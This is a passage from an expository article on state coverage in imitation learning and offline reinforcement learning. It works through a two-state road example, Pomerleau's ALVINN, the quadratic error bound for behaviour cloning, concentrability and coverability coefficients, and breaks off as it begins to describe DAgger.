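# State coverage in offline reinforcement learning and imitation from expert demonstrations

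## Policies, data distributions and learned models

Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning are machine learning methods that use recordings of past decisions to train a system to make new ones. In imitation learning, the recordings come from an expert, such as a human driver, and the system learns to act like the expert. In offline reinforcement learning, they may come from anyone, competent or not. Each recorded step has a score, and the system looks for a way of acting that scores better than the recorded behavior. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game-playing among the uses of imitation learning. Learning from recordings is most attractive where trial and error is too dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine,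 where letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals already have years of treatment histories.

State coverage is the extent to which the recordings contain the situations that the trained system will meet when it acts by itself. It matters especially for systems that act, because their actions affect what they meet next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets its next photograph from the same source, but a car that steers badly gets a view of the road that the expert driver never had. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift. It can grow, since one mistake may lead to states where more mistakes follow (compounding error).

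### The road example

A small driving task illustrates the basic terms. A state describes the situation at one moment, completely enough that the next state depends only on it and on the action taken. The task has two states, on the road and off it, and two actions, going straight and turning. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the horizon T (written H in many papers) is its number of steps. In this example, T = 100 and the car is on the road at the first step. Each step that the car spends off the road has a cost of 1. Most papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

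| State | Action | Next state | In the expert's recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the road | straight | on the road | yes, at every step |
| on the road | turn | off the road | never |
| off the road | straight | off the road | never |
| off the road | turn | on the road | never |

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. The expert's policy is to go straight on the road and turn back if the car is in the field. The expert's car is never in the field, so the demonstrations never show the expert turning back.

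The occupancy of a policy, d^π, is how often the policy visits each state over an episode. Levine and colleagues average it over the time steps. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate occupancy for each step and count pairs of state and action, which is the finer description. With the averaged version, the expected total cost of a policy has a simple form, where c(s) is the cost of one step in state s:

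J(π) = T · Σ_s d^π(s) · c(s)

A policy that spends a tenth of its time off the road therefore has a cost of 10 per episode. The expert has occupancy 1 on the road and 0 off it, so its cost is 0.

The data distribution μ is how often each state-action pair appears in the training data. In this example, μ puts all its weight on one pair, going straight on the road. The training support (informally, the data manifold) is the set of states that appear in the data with non-negligible frequency, and here it contains one state. Much of the theory compares d^π with μ through the ratio d^π/μ, whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient. If a policy ever leaves this road, the ratio has a zero denominator at the pairs the policy visits off the road.

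### Three things to learn from the same recordings

The simplest way to train a policy from the recordings is behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the action the expert took in each state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how the method splits whole episodes into separate state-action pairs before training on them. This discards the order of events and any information about what an action leads to, since the pairs do not include the next state.

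One can instead train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It does not choose actions itself, but a planner can search its predictions for a good sequence of actions, or a learner can use it to generate artificial experience. In reinforcement learning, "model" on its own usually means a dynamics model. Rawat (2026) warns economists about this usage in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, since for them a model is a theory of preferences, beliefs and constraints.

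The remaining option is a next-token sequence model, such as a language model, which reads a sequence of symbols (tokens) and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. A model trained on the moves of recorded chess games learns to continue games. Rawat points out that a next-token model is a policy whose actions are the words in its vocabulary, and Foster and colleagues likewise treat text generation as imitation learning.

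The sequence model is a separate case because it may have two kinds of state. If we treat it as a policy over tokens, its state is the sequence of tokens so far, and the dynamics are trivial because each step only adds one token. But the moves also produce a position on a chessboard, which the move list does not show. To always produce legal moves, the model has to infer something equivalent to that position from the moves. The states and transition rules that its predictions imply are its implicit world model. Whether a trained network contains a good world model has to be tested experimentally, and low prediction error on expert games is not sufficient evidence that it does.

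"Coverage" also has two meanings, one for each kind of state. Different orders of moves can reach the same position, so a row of moves can be new even when the recordings contain the resulting position many times. If a row does appear in the recordings, so does its position. Some sequence models avoid this complication because their rows include the states. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design that Rawat describes, takes states, actions and the total reward still to come as input and predicts the next action, so it does not have to reconstruct a hidden board.

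### Offline and interactive learning

An offline learner trains on a fixed set of recordings and does not act in the environment until training is over. An interactive learner (most papers write "online") acts during training and adds what it observes to its data. Off-policy methods are not necessarily offline. As Levine and colleagues explain, they can learn from data that another policy produced, but many keep collecting their own data as they train.

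A learner can interact with the environment alone or with an expert as well. In the online reinforcement learning that Xie and colleagues study, the learner picks a policy in each round, runs it, and observes the resulting states and rewards, without help from an expert. In online imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues define it, the learner also runs its own policy, but the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.

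In the two-state road example, suppose an interactive learner slips off the road once. If an expert is in the passenger seat, the expert can add the label "turn" to the data, and that one label is enough to show the learner what to do off the road. Without an expert, the learner has to try both actions there and see which one ends the costs. An offline learner can neither ask an expert nor try the actions, because it has only the recordings, however many there are.

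### Measuring the fit

Guarantees about learned policies rest on assumptions about what the learner can represent and on measures of how closely it matches the expert.

Realizability is the assumption that the true policy, value function or dynamics lies in the class being fitted. (A value function gives the expected total future reward from a given state, or from a given state and action.) For imitation, Foster and colleagues state it as requiring the class of candidate policies to contain the expert's policy. Suppose the class for the road consists only of policies that ignore the state. One of them, "always go straight", matches every recorded action, but realizability fails because the expert would turn back from the field. A perfect fit to the recordings therefore does not establish realizability, because the assumption also covers the parts of the expert's policy that nobody recorded.

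Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the observed action. If the expert went straight, the loss is about 0.01 when the learner gave that action probability 0.99, 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If an expert always goes straight and a learner does so with probability 0.99, the distance between their action distributions is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. When the expert always takes the same action in a state, the distance is the learner's probability x of doing something else there. The learner's log loss in that state is −ln(1 − x), which is never smaller than x, so a low loss in a recorded state means a low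 probability of error there.

### Every off-road rule fits equally well

Suppose the learner has 50 recorded episodes, which makes 5,000 pairs of state and action, all of them "on the road, straight". The log loss that Santana gives for behaviour cloning with discrete actions adds one term per recorded pair, so the total is

−5,000 · ln π(straight | on the road).

Let q be the learner's probability of turning back when it is off the road. The formula does not contain q, so the recordings fit every value of q from 0 to 1 equally well, and another million episodes from the same expert would not change that.

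If the learner goes straight on the road with probability exactly 1, q doesn't matter, because the car never leaves the road. This condition is hard to meet because the softmax, the usual output layer for discrete actions, gives every action some positive probability, so a learner that samples its actions from it will sometimes turn. Santana also lists noisy sensors, delayed controls and chance events in the environment as sources of deviation. The calculations below cover three off-road rules for a learner that turns off the road with probability 0.01 at each step it spends on the road.

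| Rule off the road | Log loss on the 50 recordings | Expected cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| always straight (q = 0) | 50.3 | 36.6 |
| toss a coin (q = 0.5) | 50.3 | 1.9 |
| always turn back (q = 1) | 50.3 | 0.98 |

The loss is the same in every row, but the cost varies by a factor of about 37. The simplest rule that fits the recordings, "go straight whatever the state", has the highest cost.

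The other two learned objects have the same problem. A dynamics model that predicts "on the road" after every action in every state makes no error on these recordings, but a planner that uses it will treat turning as harmless. The dynamics model lacks data for three of the four state-action pairs, including one that starts on the road, whereas the policy lacked data for only one of the two states. A sequence model trained on the moves alone can perfectly predict a hundred repetitions of the word "straight" without representing a road.

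A trained system gives some output in every state, including states its data doesn't cover. In an example from Rawat, an engine has low or high mileage, and at each step its owner keeps or replaces it. The log contains forty transitions for each of three state-action pairs, and none for replacing the engine at high mileage. The true value of that missing choice is 4.31. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that estimates values by repeated regression, puts it at 0, because a small penalty in the regression pulls any coefficient without data to zero. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data, puts it at −2.78. With no data on this choice, both estimates come from the penalties. Both methods value keeping the high-mileage engine at about 2.0, so a policy that picks the higher estimate keeps it, although the exact values favour replacement.

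The two states in the road example have nothing in common, but the view from the edge of a real lane looks much like the view from the middle, so a network may carry the right steering over from one to the other. Santana includes such generalization to undemonstrated states in the aim of imitation learning. Whether it happens depends on the network and the task, and a low training loss is not evidence that it will. The usual guarantee of supervised learning covers inputs from the same distribution as the training data. As Levine and colleagues stress, this guarantee no longer holds once the policy reaches states outside that distribution, and a policy meant to do better than its data must sometimes act differently from the data.

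## Behaviour cloning and its quadratic error bound, 1989 to 2010

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, when he was teaching a van to drive. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), used a small neural network to choose a steering direction from a coarse camera image of the road. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) traces behaviour cloning back to his first paper on it. But the network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) was trained on 1,200 artificial road images and had not yet learned from a driver. A program drew the images by varying nearly 200 parameters. One was the vehicle's position relative to the centre of the road, so the training set included badly placed vehicles from the start. Because the road's position in every image was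 known, the program could also calculate the correct steering.

This network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of campus at half a metre per second. But if the simulated roads in its training images had gentler bends than the real one, a sharp curve would confuse it, and Pomerleau thought that an image generator for multi-lane or off-road driving would be prohibitively complex. He wanted the network to learn from a human driver instead. He already warned in the 1989 paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

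### Why good driving was not enough

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau paired each camera image with the direction a person was steering at that moment. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings had no images of the road from a metre too far left and no examples of the steering that would correct the error. In the two-state road example, the expert likewise never shows the learner how to turn back.

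In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) rejected the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch the learning off each time the driver steered away from the centre, or the network would learn to swerve too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

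He made the missing images by computer instead. He knew the camera's height and angle, and assumed the ground was flat. The program calculated which patch of ground each pixel would show if the van were shifted, found that patch in the real image and copied its brightness. The first version made 14 extra images from each real one, seven shifted left and seven shifted right in steps of 0.25 metres. The thesis version also made 14, with random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees in either direction.

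A shifted view includes ground that the real camera never saw, and the program had to fill it in. Pomerleau's first method copied the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways at the edge of the image. Both the length of the smear and the correct steering depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. Images of a real road had no smear, and the network drove poorly. Pomerleau then extended the lines parallel to the van's direction of travel. On 100 test images, this reduced the average steering error from 3.5 output units to 2.2. Artificial data can fill a gap in coverage and still teach the wrong rule if it differs systematically from the inputs the system will receive in use.

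Each shifted image also needed a new steering label. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the centre of the road, at the distance l that the van would cover in two or three seconds. The label for the shifted van was the arc that leads to the same point. If the van would miss that point by a distance d when driving straight ahead, the arc has radius

r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

Suppose the driver is going straight, l is 20 metres, and the program shifts the van half a metre to the right. Then d = 0.5 and r is about 400 metres, so the label changes from "straight ahead" to a gentle left turn that no human demonstrated. The method adds new states to the data distribution μ and calculates their labels from geometry. This is possible because it is easy to calculate how a small sideways shift changes the view and the steering, but few tasks allow such a simple calculation.

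Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of a paved bicycle path. The first trained only on unaltered camera images and soon drove off the right side. The second also trained on shifted and rotated images. It stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third also kept a buffer of 200 earlier images, so that recent ones could not dominate its training. It averaged 2.7 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres. All three trained on the same number of images, so the difference in performance came from the choice of images.

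Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on its having overlearned the long right turn at the end of the training stretch. The training data also lacked examples of recovering from errors. The shifted images helped with both problems, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

Good recordings could leave out rare traffic scenes as well as positions on the road. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared. After he added modelled versions of such rare scenes to the data, a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

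### The theorem and its proof

Pomerleau's work showed that expert demonstrations leave a gap in state coverage and that this gap could be filled for road driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general upper bound on the error the gap can cause, which grows with the square of the horizon.

Suppose that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then the learner's expected total cost satisfies

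J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The proof assumes, for simplicity, that the error probability is at most ε at every step. Suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars and face the same random events, so that the same action in the same state takes both to the same next state. Until the learner makes its first mistake, the two cars are always in the same state. The first mistake must therefore happen in a state that the expert also visits, where the bound on the error probability applies. The chance that it happens at any particular step is at most ε, so the chance that it has happened by step t is at most tε.

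After the first mistake, we assume the worst, namely that the learner pays 1 at every step where the expert would have paid 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and the total over the episode is at most

ε + 2ε + … + Tε = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

If ε is only an average over the steps, the chance of a mistake during the episode is still at most Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the total cost, so the bound is again T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect. Since the total cost of an episode of T steps is at most T, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the order of the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

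### A learner that never comes back

No proof can replace T² with T, because the road example contains a learner whose cost grows with the square of the horizon. This learner turns off the road with probability ε = 0.001 at each step it spends on the road, and always goes straight once it is in the field, so it never returns. A step counts as lost if the car is off the road when the step ends.

After t steps, the car is still on the road only if the learner has gone straight t times in a row, which has probability 0.999^t. The chance that step t is lost is therefore 1 − 0.999^t. With T = 100, the expected number of lost steps is

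(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 95.11 ≈ 4.9.

Rajaraman and colleagues arrange the same sum by the time of the first mistake, which falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses T − t + 1 steps. (The earlier table of off-road rules counted where the car was at the start of each step. That convention would give 4.8 here, because it leaves out the step on which the car turns off.)

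If only the rule for the field changes, so that the learner always turns back at once, each slip loses a single step. With 100 steps and a chance of about 0.001 of slipping at each, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The exact figure is very slightly lower, because a car that is already off the road cannot slip again. The same calculation for other horizons shows how the two learners' expected losses diverge.

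| Horizon T | Lost steps, never returns | Lost steps, returns at once | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Between T = 100 and T = 200, the cost of the learner that never returns almost quadruples, while the other learner's cost doubles. For short episodes, the bound T²ε has the right order but is about twice the cost in the first column. At T = 1,000 the growth is slowing, because most episodes already contain a mistake and an episode's cost cannot exceed its number of steps.

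In about 90% of the 100-step episodes, the learner never leaves the road and drives perfectly. In the remaining 9.5%, it loses about 51 steps per episode, which brings the average loss across all episodes to 4.9. Anyone who watched a handful of test drives would probably conclude that it had learned the task.

This example assumes a learner with a given error rate, and it shows that the inequality cannot be improved when ε is all we know. It does not show what behaviour cloning will produce from given data, or that ε would stay at 0.001 if we collected more recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about the example in Ross and Bagnell's own paper, where behaviour cloning from a single expert recording does as well as the expert. The same is true on our road if the learner copies the recorded action with probability 1.

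### What ε measures

Like the off-road rules compared earlier, the two learners in the table look the same on the expert's states, where both have an error rate of 0.1%. On the states they visit themselves, the learner that never returns disagrees with the expert on about 4.9% of its steps at T = 100, because every step in the field is another mistake, while the one that turns back disagrees on only 0.1%.

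The theorem does not restrict what the learner does in states that the expert never visits, and it does not require realizability. The expert need not perform well either, because the bound only compares the learner with the expert. However, using the bound requires the true value of ε, which may be higher than the error on the training recordings, particularly if there are few of them.

The bound is also uninformative once Tε reaches 1, because it is then at least T, and the extra cost can't exceed T anyway. For a learner that is right 99% of the time, this happens at 100 steps. ALVINN could process 25 images per second, so driving half a mile at 20 miles per hour meant about 2,250 steering decisions. If each decision counts as one step, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 1 in 2,250.

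In the 1989 tests on new artificial images, ALVINN's steering was more than two output units away from the correct direction about 10% of the time, yet the network drove for several miles on simulated roads without leaving them. The theorem does not strictly apply to this test, because the images came from a generator and not from an expert's drives, but the comparison is still useful because it shows what an error count leaves out. The count treats a slightly wrong steering angle the same as driving into a ditch. A small steering error usually leaves the van on the road, and ALVINN's training set included examples of how to steer from such positions.

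Behaviour cloning also worked in later systems. Zhang and colleagues describe two from 2016, a car that drove in traffic on local roads and a quadrotor that flew along a forest trail. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) likewise contrasts the quadratic worst case with the experience of practitioners who found that cloning worked. T²ε is an upper bound, so an error well below it is not evidence against the theorem. A large T is a reason to predict failure only if there is also reason to think the learner will handle its own mistakes badly. Theory since 2020 has narrowed the conditions under which error can grow quadratically with T.

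Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well in the recordings, and the car learns to rely on it. If the car then brakes by mistake, its next input contains "braking", so it brakes again. The car may still be in the middle of its lane, but its state does not appear in the recordings, because the expert never braked there for no reason.

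In response to their own bound, Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that train the learner over several episodes of interaction and slowly shift control from the expert's policy to the learned one. These algorithms had stronger guarantees and performed better in two video games, a 3D racing game and Mario Bros. DAgger, published a year later, also trains on the states that the learner itself reaches.

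## Concentrability, 2002 to 2008

The problem Ross and Bagnell described, in which a policy is accurate on its data but unpredictable elsewhere, also arises when a system learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning theorists had been working on it since 2002, using ratios of the form d^π/μ.

### The states an optimal policy visits

Kakade and Langford (2002) showed in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that collects data by running its own policy may almost never visit the states that matter. In their example, 50 states are in a row with the goal at the right end, and two of the three actions move left. A learner that starts at the left end and picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, its data contain no evidence that moving right is better.

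Kakade and Langford therefore let the learner restart from states drawn from a distribution μ that the designer chooses. Their algorithm changes the policy in small steps. It stops when no other choice of actions would gain more than a small amount ε, averaged over the states the policy visits from those restarts. (The gain from an action, compared with what the policy does on average in that state, is the action's advantage.)

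The final policy may still be poor from the real starting states. Its shortfall against an optimal policy π* depends on the advantages in the states that π* visits, and the algorithm has made the advantages small on average over a different set of states. Switching from one average to the other costs at most the largest ratio between the two distributions, which gives

shortfall ≤ ε/(1−γ)² · max_s d^π*(s)/μ(s).

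Here γ is a discount factor, a number below 1. Many papers weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t instead of ending the episode after T steps. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which replaces T as the horizon and equals 100 when γ = 0.99. The shortfall in this formula is per step because Kakade and Langford scale values to an average reward.

Kakade and Langford described the ratio as a measure of "mismatch", and later papers call it the mismatch coefficient. It involves only one policy, π*, and it counts states without actions because their learner can still try the actions itself. They suggested choosing μ using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes. An offline learner can't choose μ, because the recorded data determine it.

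### From the largest error to the average error

Guarantees for approximate reinforcement learning at that time mostly depended on the largest error at any state. Munos (2003) pointed out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that this limited their practical use, because regression usually minimizes an average squared error. The average can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. An average error can be converted into a bound on the largest error, but Munos (2007) notes in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* that this multiplies the error by the square root of the number of states, which is 1,000 for a million states.

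Munos replaced the number of states with a ratio of distributions. In the form now standard for offline learning, the concentrability coefficient is

C = max d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all states, all actions and all policies π under consideration. Let e(s, a) be the error of some prediction for action a in state s. Its average square under a policy's occupancy satisfies

Σ d^π · e² = Σ (d^π/μ) · μ · e² ≤ C · Σ μ · e².

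So the average squared error on the states and actions the policy visits is at most C times the average squared error on the data, and the root-mean-square error is at most √C times as large. The argument works for any prediction, and later work applies the same ratio to learned dynamics models. The argument only requires μ to be positive at every state and action the policy visits.

On the two-state road, expert recordings make C infinite for any set of policies if at least one of them ever turns. A less careful driver might sometimes turn off the road, drive straight through the field for one step and turn back. If each of these three state-action pairs makes up 2.5% of the recordings, the car is off the road in 5% of the data. A policy that tosses a coin at every step spends about half its time off the road and about a quarter of its steps on each of the four pairs. The largest ratio of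 its frequency to the data's is 0.25/0.025 = 10 for pairs, the same as the ratio for the off-road state alone, 0.5/0.05.

| Recordings | Largest ratio: expert | Largest ratio: coin toss | Largest ratio: turns off and stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert only | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 5% off the road | 1.1 | about 10 | about 40 |
| all four pairs equally often | 4 | about 1 | about 4 |

The error can grow by the full factor C. Suppose a prediction is wrong by 1 for going straight in the field and exact everywhere else. Its average squared error is 0.025 on the recordings in the middle row, about 0.25 under the coin-tossing policy and 0.99 under the policy that stays in the field.

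Calculating C requires knowing the dynamics, because C depends on which states each policy would visit. The recordings show only μ. In practice, C is usually an assumption in a theorem, and few people could calculate it for a real data set.

### Fitted Q-iteration

The ratio appears in the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a complete learning algorithm. The algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It learns from recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

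In its first round, fitted Q-iteration fits a regression that predicts the reward from the state and action. In each later round, it sets the target for each recorded step to the reward plus the highest value that the previous round's estimate assigns to any action in the next state, then refits the regression. After k rounds, the estimate covers k steps into the future, and a policy with k steps left takes the action with the highest value in that estimate.

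In the road example, the reward is −1 for each step that starts off the road and 0 otherwise. If the recordings contain all four pairs, the estimates are as follows.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the road, straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on the road, turn | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| off the road, straight | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| off the road, turn | −1 | −1 | −1 |

From the second round on, going straight on the road and turning back from the field have the highest values. The algorithm builds this policy from single steps, so no expert has to demonstrate it from start to finish. Because this world is deterministic, one example of each pair is enough. If the data contains only expert recordings, a regression that leaves unrecorded pairs at 0, like the one in Rawat's engine example, gives all four pairs the value 0 in every round, so turning off the road ties with going straight.

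#### How the errors add up

In larger problems, each regression fits its target with some error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the data in each round. Three steps lead from ε to the loss of the final policy.

1. The error of the round-k estimate for a state and action is at most the regression error made there in round k, plus the error that the previous estimate makes in the next state. In the worst case, this second error belongs to whichever next action has the largest one.
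2. Average this over the states and actions that some policy visits at a given step. The regression error contributes at most √C · ε. The remaining part is an average over the states and actions visited one step later by a policy that continues with the worst action. The same argument applies to it, so after k rounds the average error is at most k · √C · ε.
3. With k steps left, the final policy may choose a bad action because it overestimates that action or underestimates the best one. Each mistake accounts for up to k · √C · ε, so the choice loses at most 2k · √C · ε on average.

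Adding the losses from k = 1 to k = T gives

expected loss ≤ T(T + 1) · √C · ε.

Because the argument goes step by step, C here is the largest ratio at any single step, still taken over all policies. For the recordings with 5% off the road, C is 40. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 64 lost steps out of 100. If all four pairs were equally common, C would be 4 and the bound would be about 20.

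The bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell's does. But here ε is an error in predicted value rather than a rate of disagreement with the expert, and the bound gives no guarantee unless the data cover every state-action pair that any policy can reach.

#### Realizability is not enough

The best-known result of this kind concerns fitted value iteration, a close relative that estimates one value per state. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, assumed a simulator that can try every action from any state. With enough samples and enough rounds, the loss of the final policy comes as close as one likes to

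2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · (inherent Bellman error),

where the squared horizon appears as 1/(1−γ)². The inherent Bellman error measures the worst mismatch between the targets and the class of functions the regression can fit. Take any function in the class, calculate the targets it would produce for the next round, and find the distance to the closest function in the class. The largest such distance is the inherent Bellman error.

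This is a stronger requirement than realizability. Munos and Szepesvári cite small counterexamples by Baird (1995) and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) in which the class contains the optimal value function and every target is computed exactly, yet the estimates grow without limit. In these examples, the class does not contain the intermediate targets. A class that contains every target satisfies Bellman completeness. Xie and colleagues name Bellman completeness and concentrability as the two conditions under which fitted Q-iteration is known to succeed.

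Part of the 2008 analysis also applies to a fixed set of recordings, although the analysis assumes a simulator. Munos and Szepesvári compared drawing fresh samples in every round with reusing one set throughout. They expected reuse to amplify errors, but found the effect mild and concluded that reuse is more efficient when γ is close to 1. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos then studied learning without a simulator, from a single recorded trajectory of one fixed policy, in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (2008).

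The coefficient is still in use. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) credits it to Munos's work and gives bounds that grow polynomially with it.

### Weaker forms of the condition

Fitted Q-iteration needs the ratio to be finite for all policies because, in step 2 of the argument, the continuation with the largest error could be any policy, including one that nobody would want to run. A learner that considers fewer policies needs less coverage. If only the expert and the coin-tosser are candidates, C for the recordings with 5% off the road falls from 40 to 10. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) restricts the choice of the next action to a set of policies Π. Its bound contains a smaller coefficient C(Π), plus a term for what the learner may lose if the best policy is outside the set. Since 2019, researchers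 have asked whether coverage of one good policy could be enough.

Early papers also differ in which probability they divide by μ. The simplest version uses the probability of each possible next state after a single action. Munos and Szepesvári show that this version gives a guarantee from every starting state, but the ratio is often very large when the dynamics are deterministic. In a row of a million states with equal data on each, an action leads to one state with certainty, so the ratio is 1 divided by one millionth, or a million.

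The alternative is to divide the distribution of states after m steps by μ. Suppose that episodes in this row start in every state with equal probability, and that each action moves the learner at most one place. The learner can reach a state in m steps only from the 2m + 1 places within m moves of it, so the state's ratio is at most 2m + 1. Munos and Szepesvári average these ratios over m, with weight (1−γ)² · m · γ^(m−1). For γ = 0.9 the average is at most 39, however long the row is. With this average, the guarantee applies to the average over starting states but no longer to each of them.

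Even this version uses the largest ratio at each number of steps, so a single very rare state can make it too large to be useful. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) bounded the loss with an average of the squared ratio instead. If a policy spends a millionth of its time on a state-action pair that makes up a billionth of the data, the largest ratio is at least 1,000, but this pair adds only 0.001 to the average squared ratio over the data.

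#### Linear models

All these ratios treat two states as unrelated, however similar they are, but a regression does not. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) accounts for this with a coefficient that divides the average squared error under the policy by the average squared error under the data, and takes the largest value that any function in the class can produce.

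For a linear model, this becomes a condition on features, the numbers φ(s, a) that describe a state and action. If every possible error is a weighted sum w · φ(s, a), its average square is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ (the feature covariance matrix, without subtracting the mean). The condition is that

wᵀΣ_π w ≤ C · wᵀΣ_μ w for every w,

with Σ_π averaged over the policy's states and actions and Σ_μ over the data.

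Suppose a car's error is a linear function, a + bx, of its position x, measured in metres to the right of the lane's centre. Half of the recordings have the car half a metre to the left, the other half have it half a metre to the right, and the policy drives two metres to the right. The occupancy ratio is infinite because no recording has the car there. The average squared error on the data is a² + b²/4, and the squared error at two metres, (a + 2b)², can be up to 17 times as large, so C is 17. If every recording had the car in the centre, the data could not determine the slope b, and C would be infinite.

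The value of 17 depends entirely on the assumption that values follow a straight line. If the lane ends in a ditch at 1.5 metres, the true values drop sharply there, and a line fitted near the centre can be wrong by any amount. Linear models can work with less state coverage only because they rely on stronger assumptions about the states missing from the data.

### Coverability

A large C may be the fault of the recordings, or it may be unavoidable. Xie and colleagues separated the two cases by asking for the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by somebody with complete knowledge of the environment:

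C_cov = min over μ of max d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a).

They call this minimum the coverability coefficient, C_cov. They define μ separately for each step, as they do the occupancies. Because C_cov is a minimum over μ, it depends only on the environment and the set of policies, so new recordings can change C but not C_cov.

Xie and colleagues also show how to calculate C_cov. At a given step, each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives a sum for each step, and C_cov is the largest of these sums. No μ can achieve a smaller C, because each highest probability is at most C times μ for that pair, and μ adds up to 1, so the sum is at most C. A μ proportional to the highest probabilities achieves the sum exactly.

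In the road example, for each of the four pairs and each step after the first, some policy reaches that pair at that step with certainty, so C_cov is 4. C is infinite for expert recordings from the same road. The difference comes entirely from how people collected the data, and a driver who spends equal time on all four pairs would remove it.

C_cov is never larger than the number of state-action pairs, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the learner sees a camera image instead of the words "on the road", and each image shows which of the two states the car is in. There may be millions of images, but no policy controls which image of the road comes up. The probabilities of all the images of one state add up to 1, so C_cov is still at most 4. Xie and colleagues prove this in general, and also show that C_cov does not grow when the state includes things the learner's actions cannot affect, such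 as the weather.

Xie and colleagues' main theorem is about online learning. It concerns an existing algorithm called GOLF, which in each episode runs the policy that is best under the most optimistic value function compatible with its data. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, GOLF's total shortfall over N episodes grows roughly like T · √(C_cov · N), times a factor for the size of the function class. GOLF is not given the ideal μ and does not search for it. A small C_cov limits how many substantially new state distributions it can encounter. The theorem assumes Bellman completeness, and Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability would be enough.

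In some environments, C_cov is so large that no realistic data set has a small C. The road becomes such an environment if we define the state as the full list of past actions, as in next-token prediction. At step t there are then 2^t combinations of a past list and a next action, and for each one, some policy reaches it with certainty. C_cov is therefore at least 1,024 for a 10-step episode and about 10³⁰ for a 100-step one, even though the car is always in one of two places.

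## Interactive correction by the expert, from 2011

One remedy for states missing from the recordings is to let the learner make mistakes while the expert is still available to correct them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) built an algorithm on this idea, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They presented it at a conference in 2011, and many later methods are variants of it. Its simplest form works as follows.

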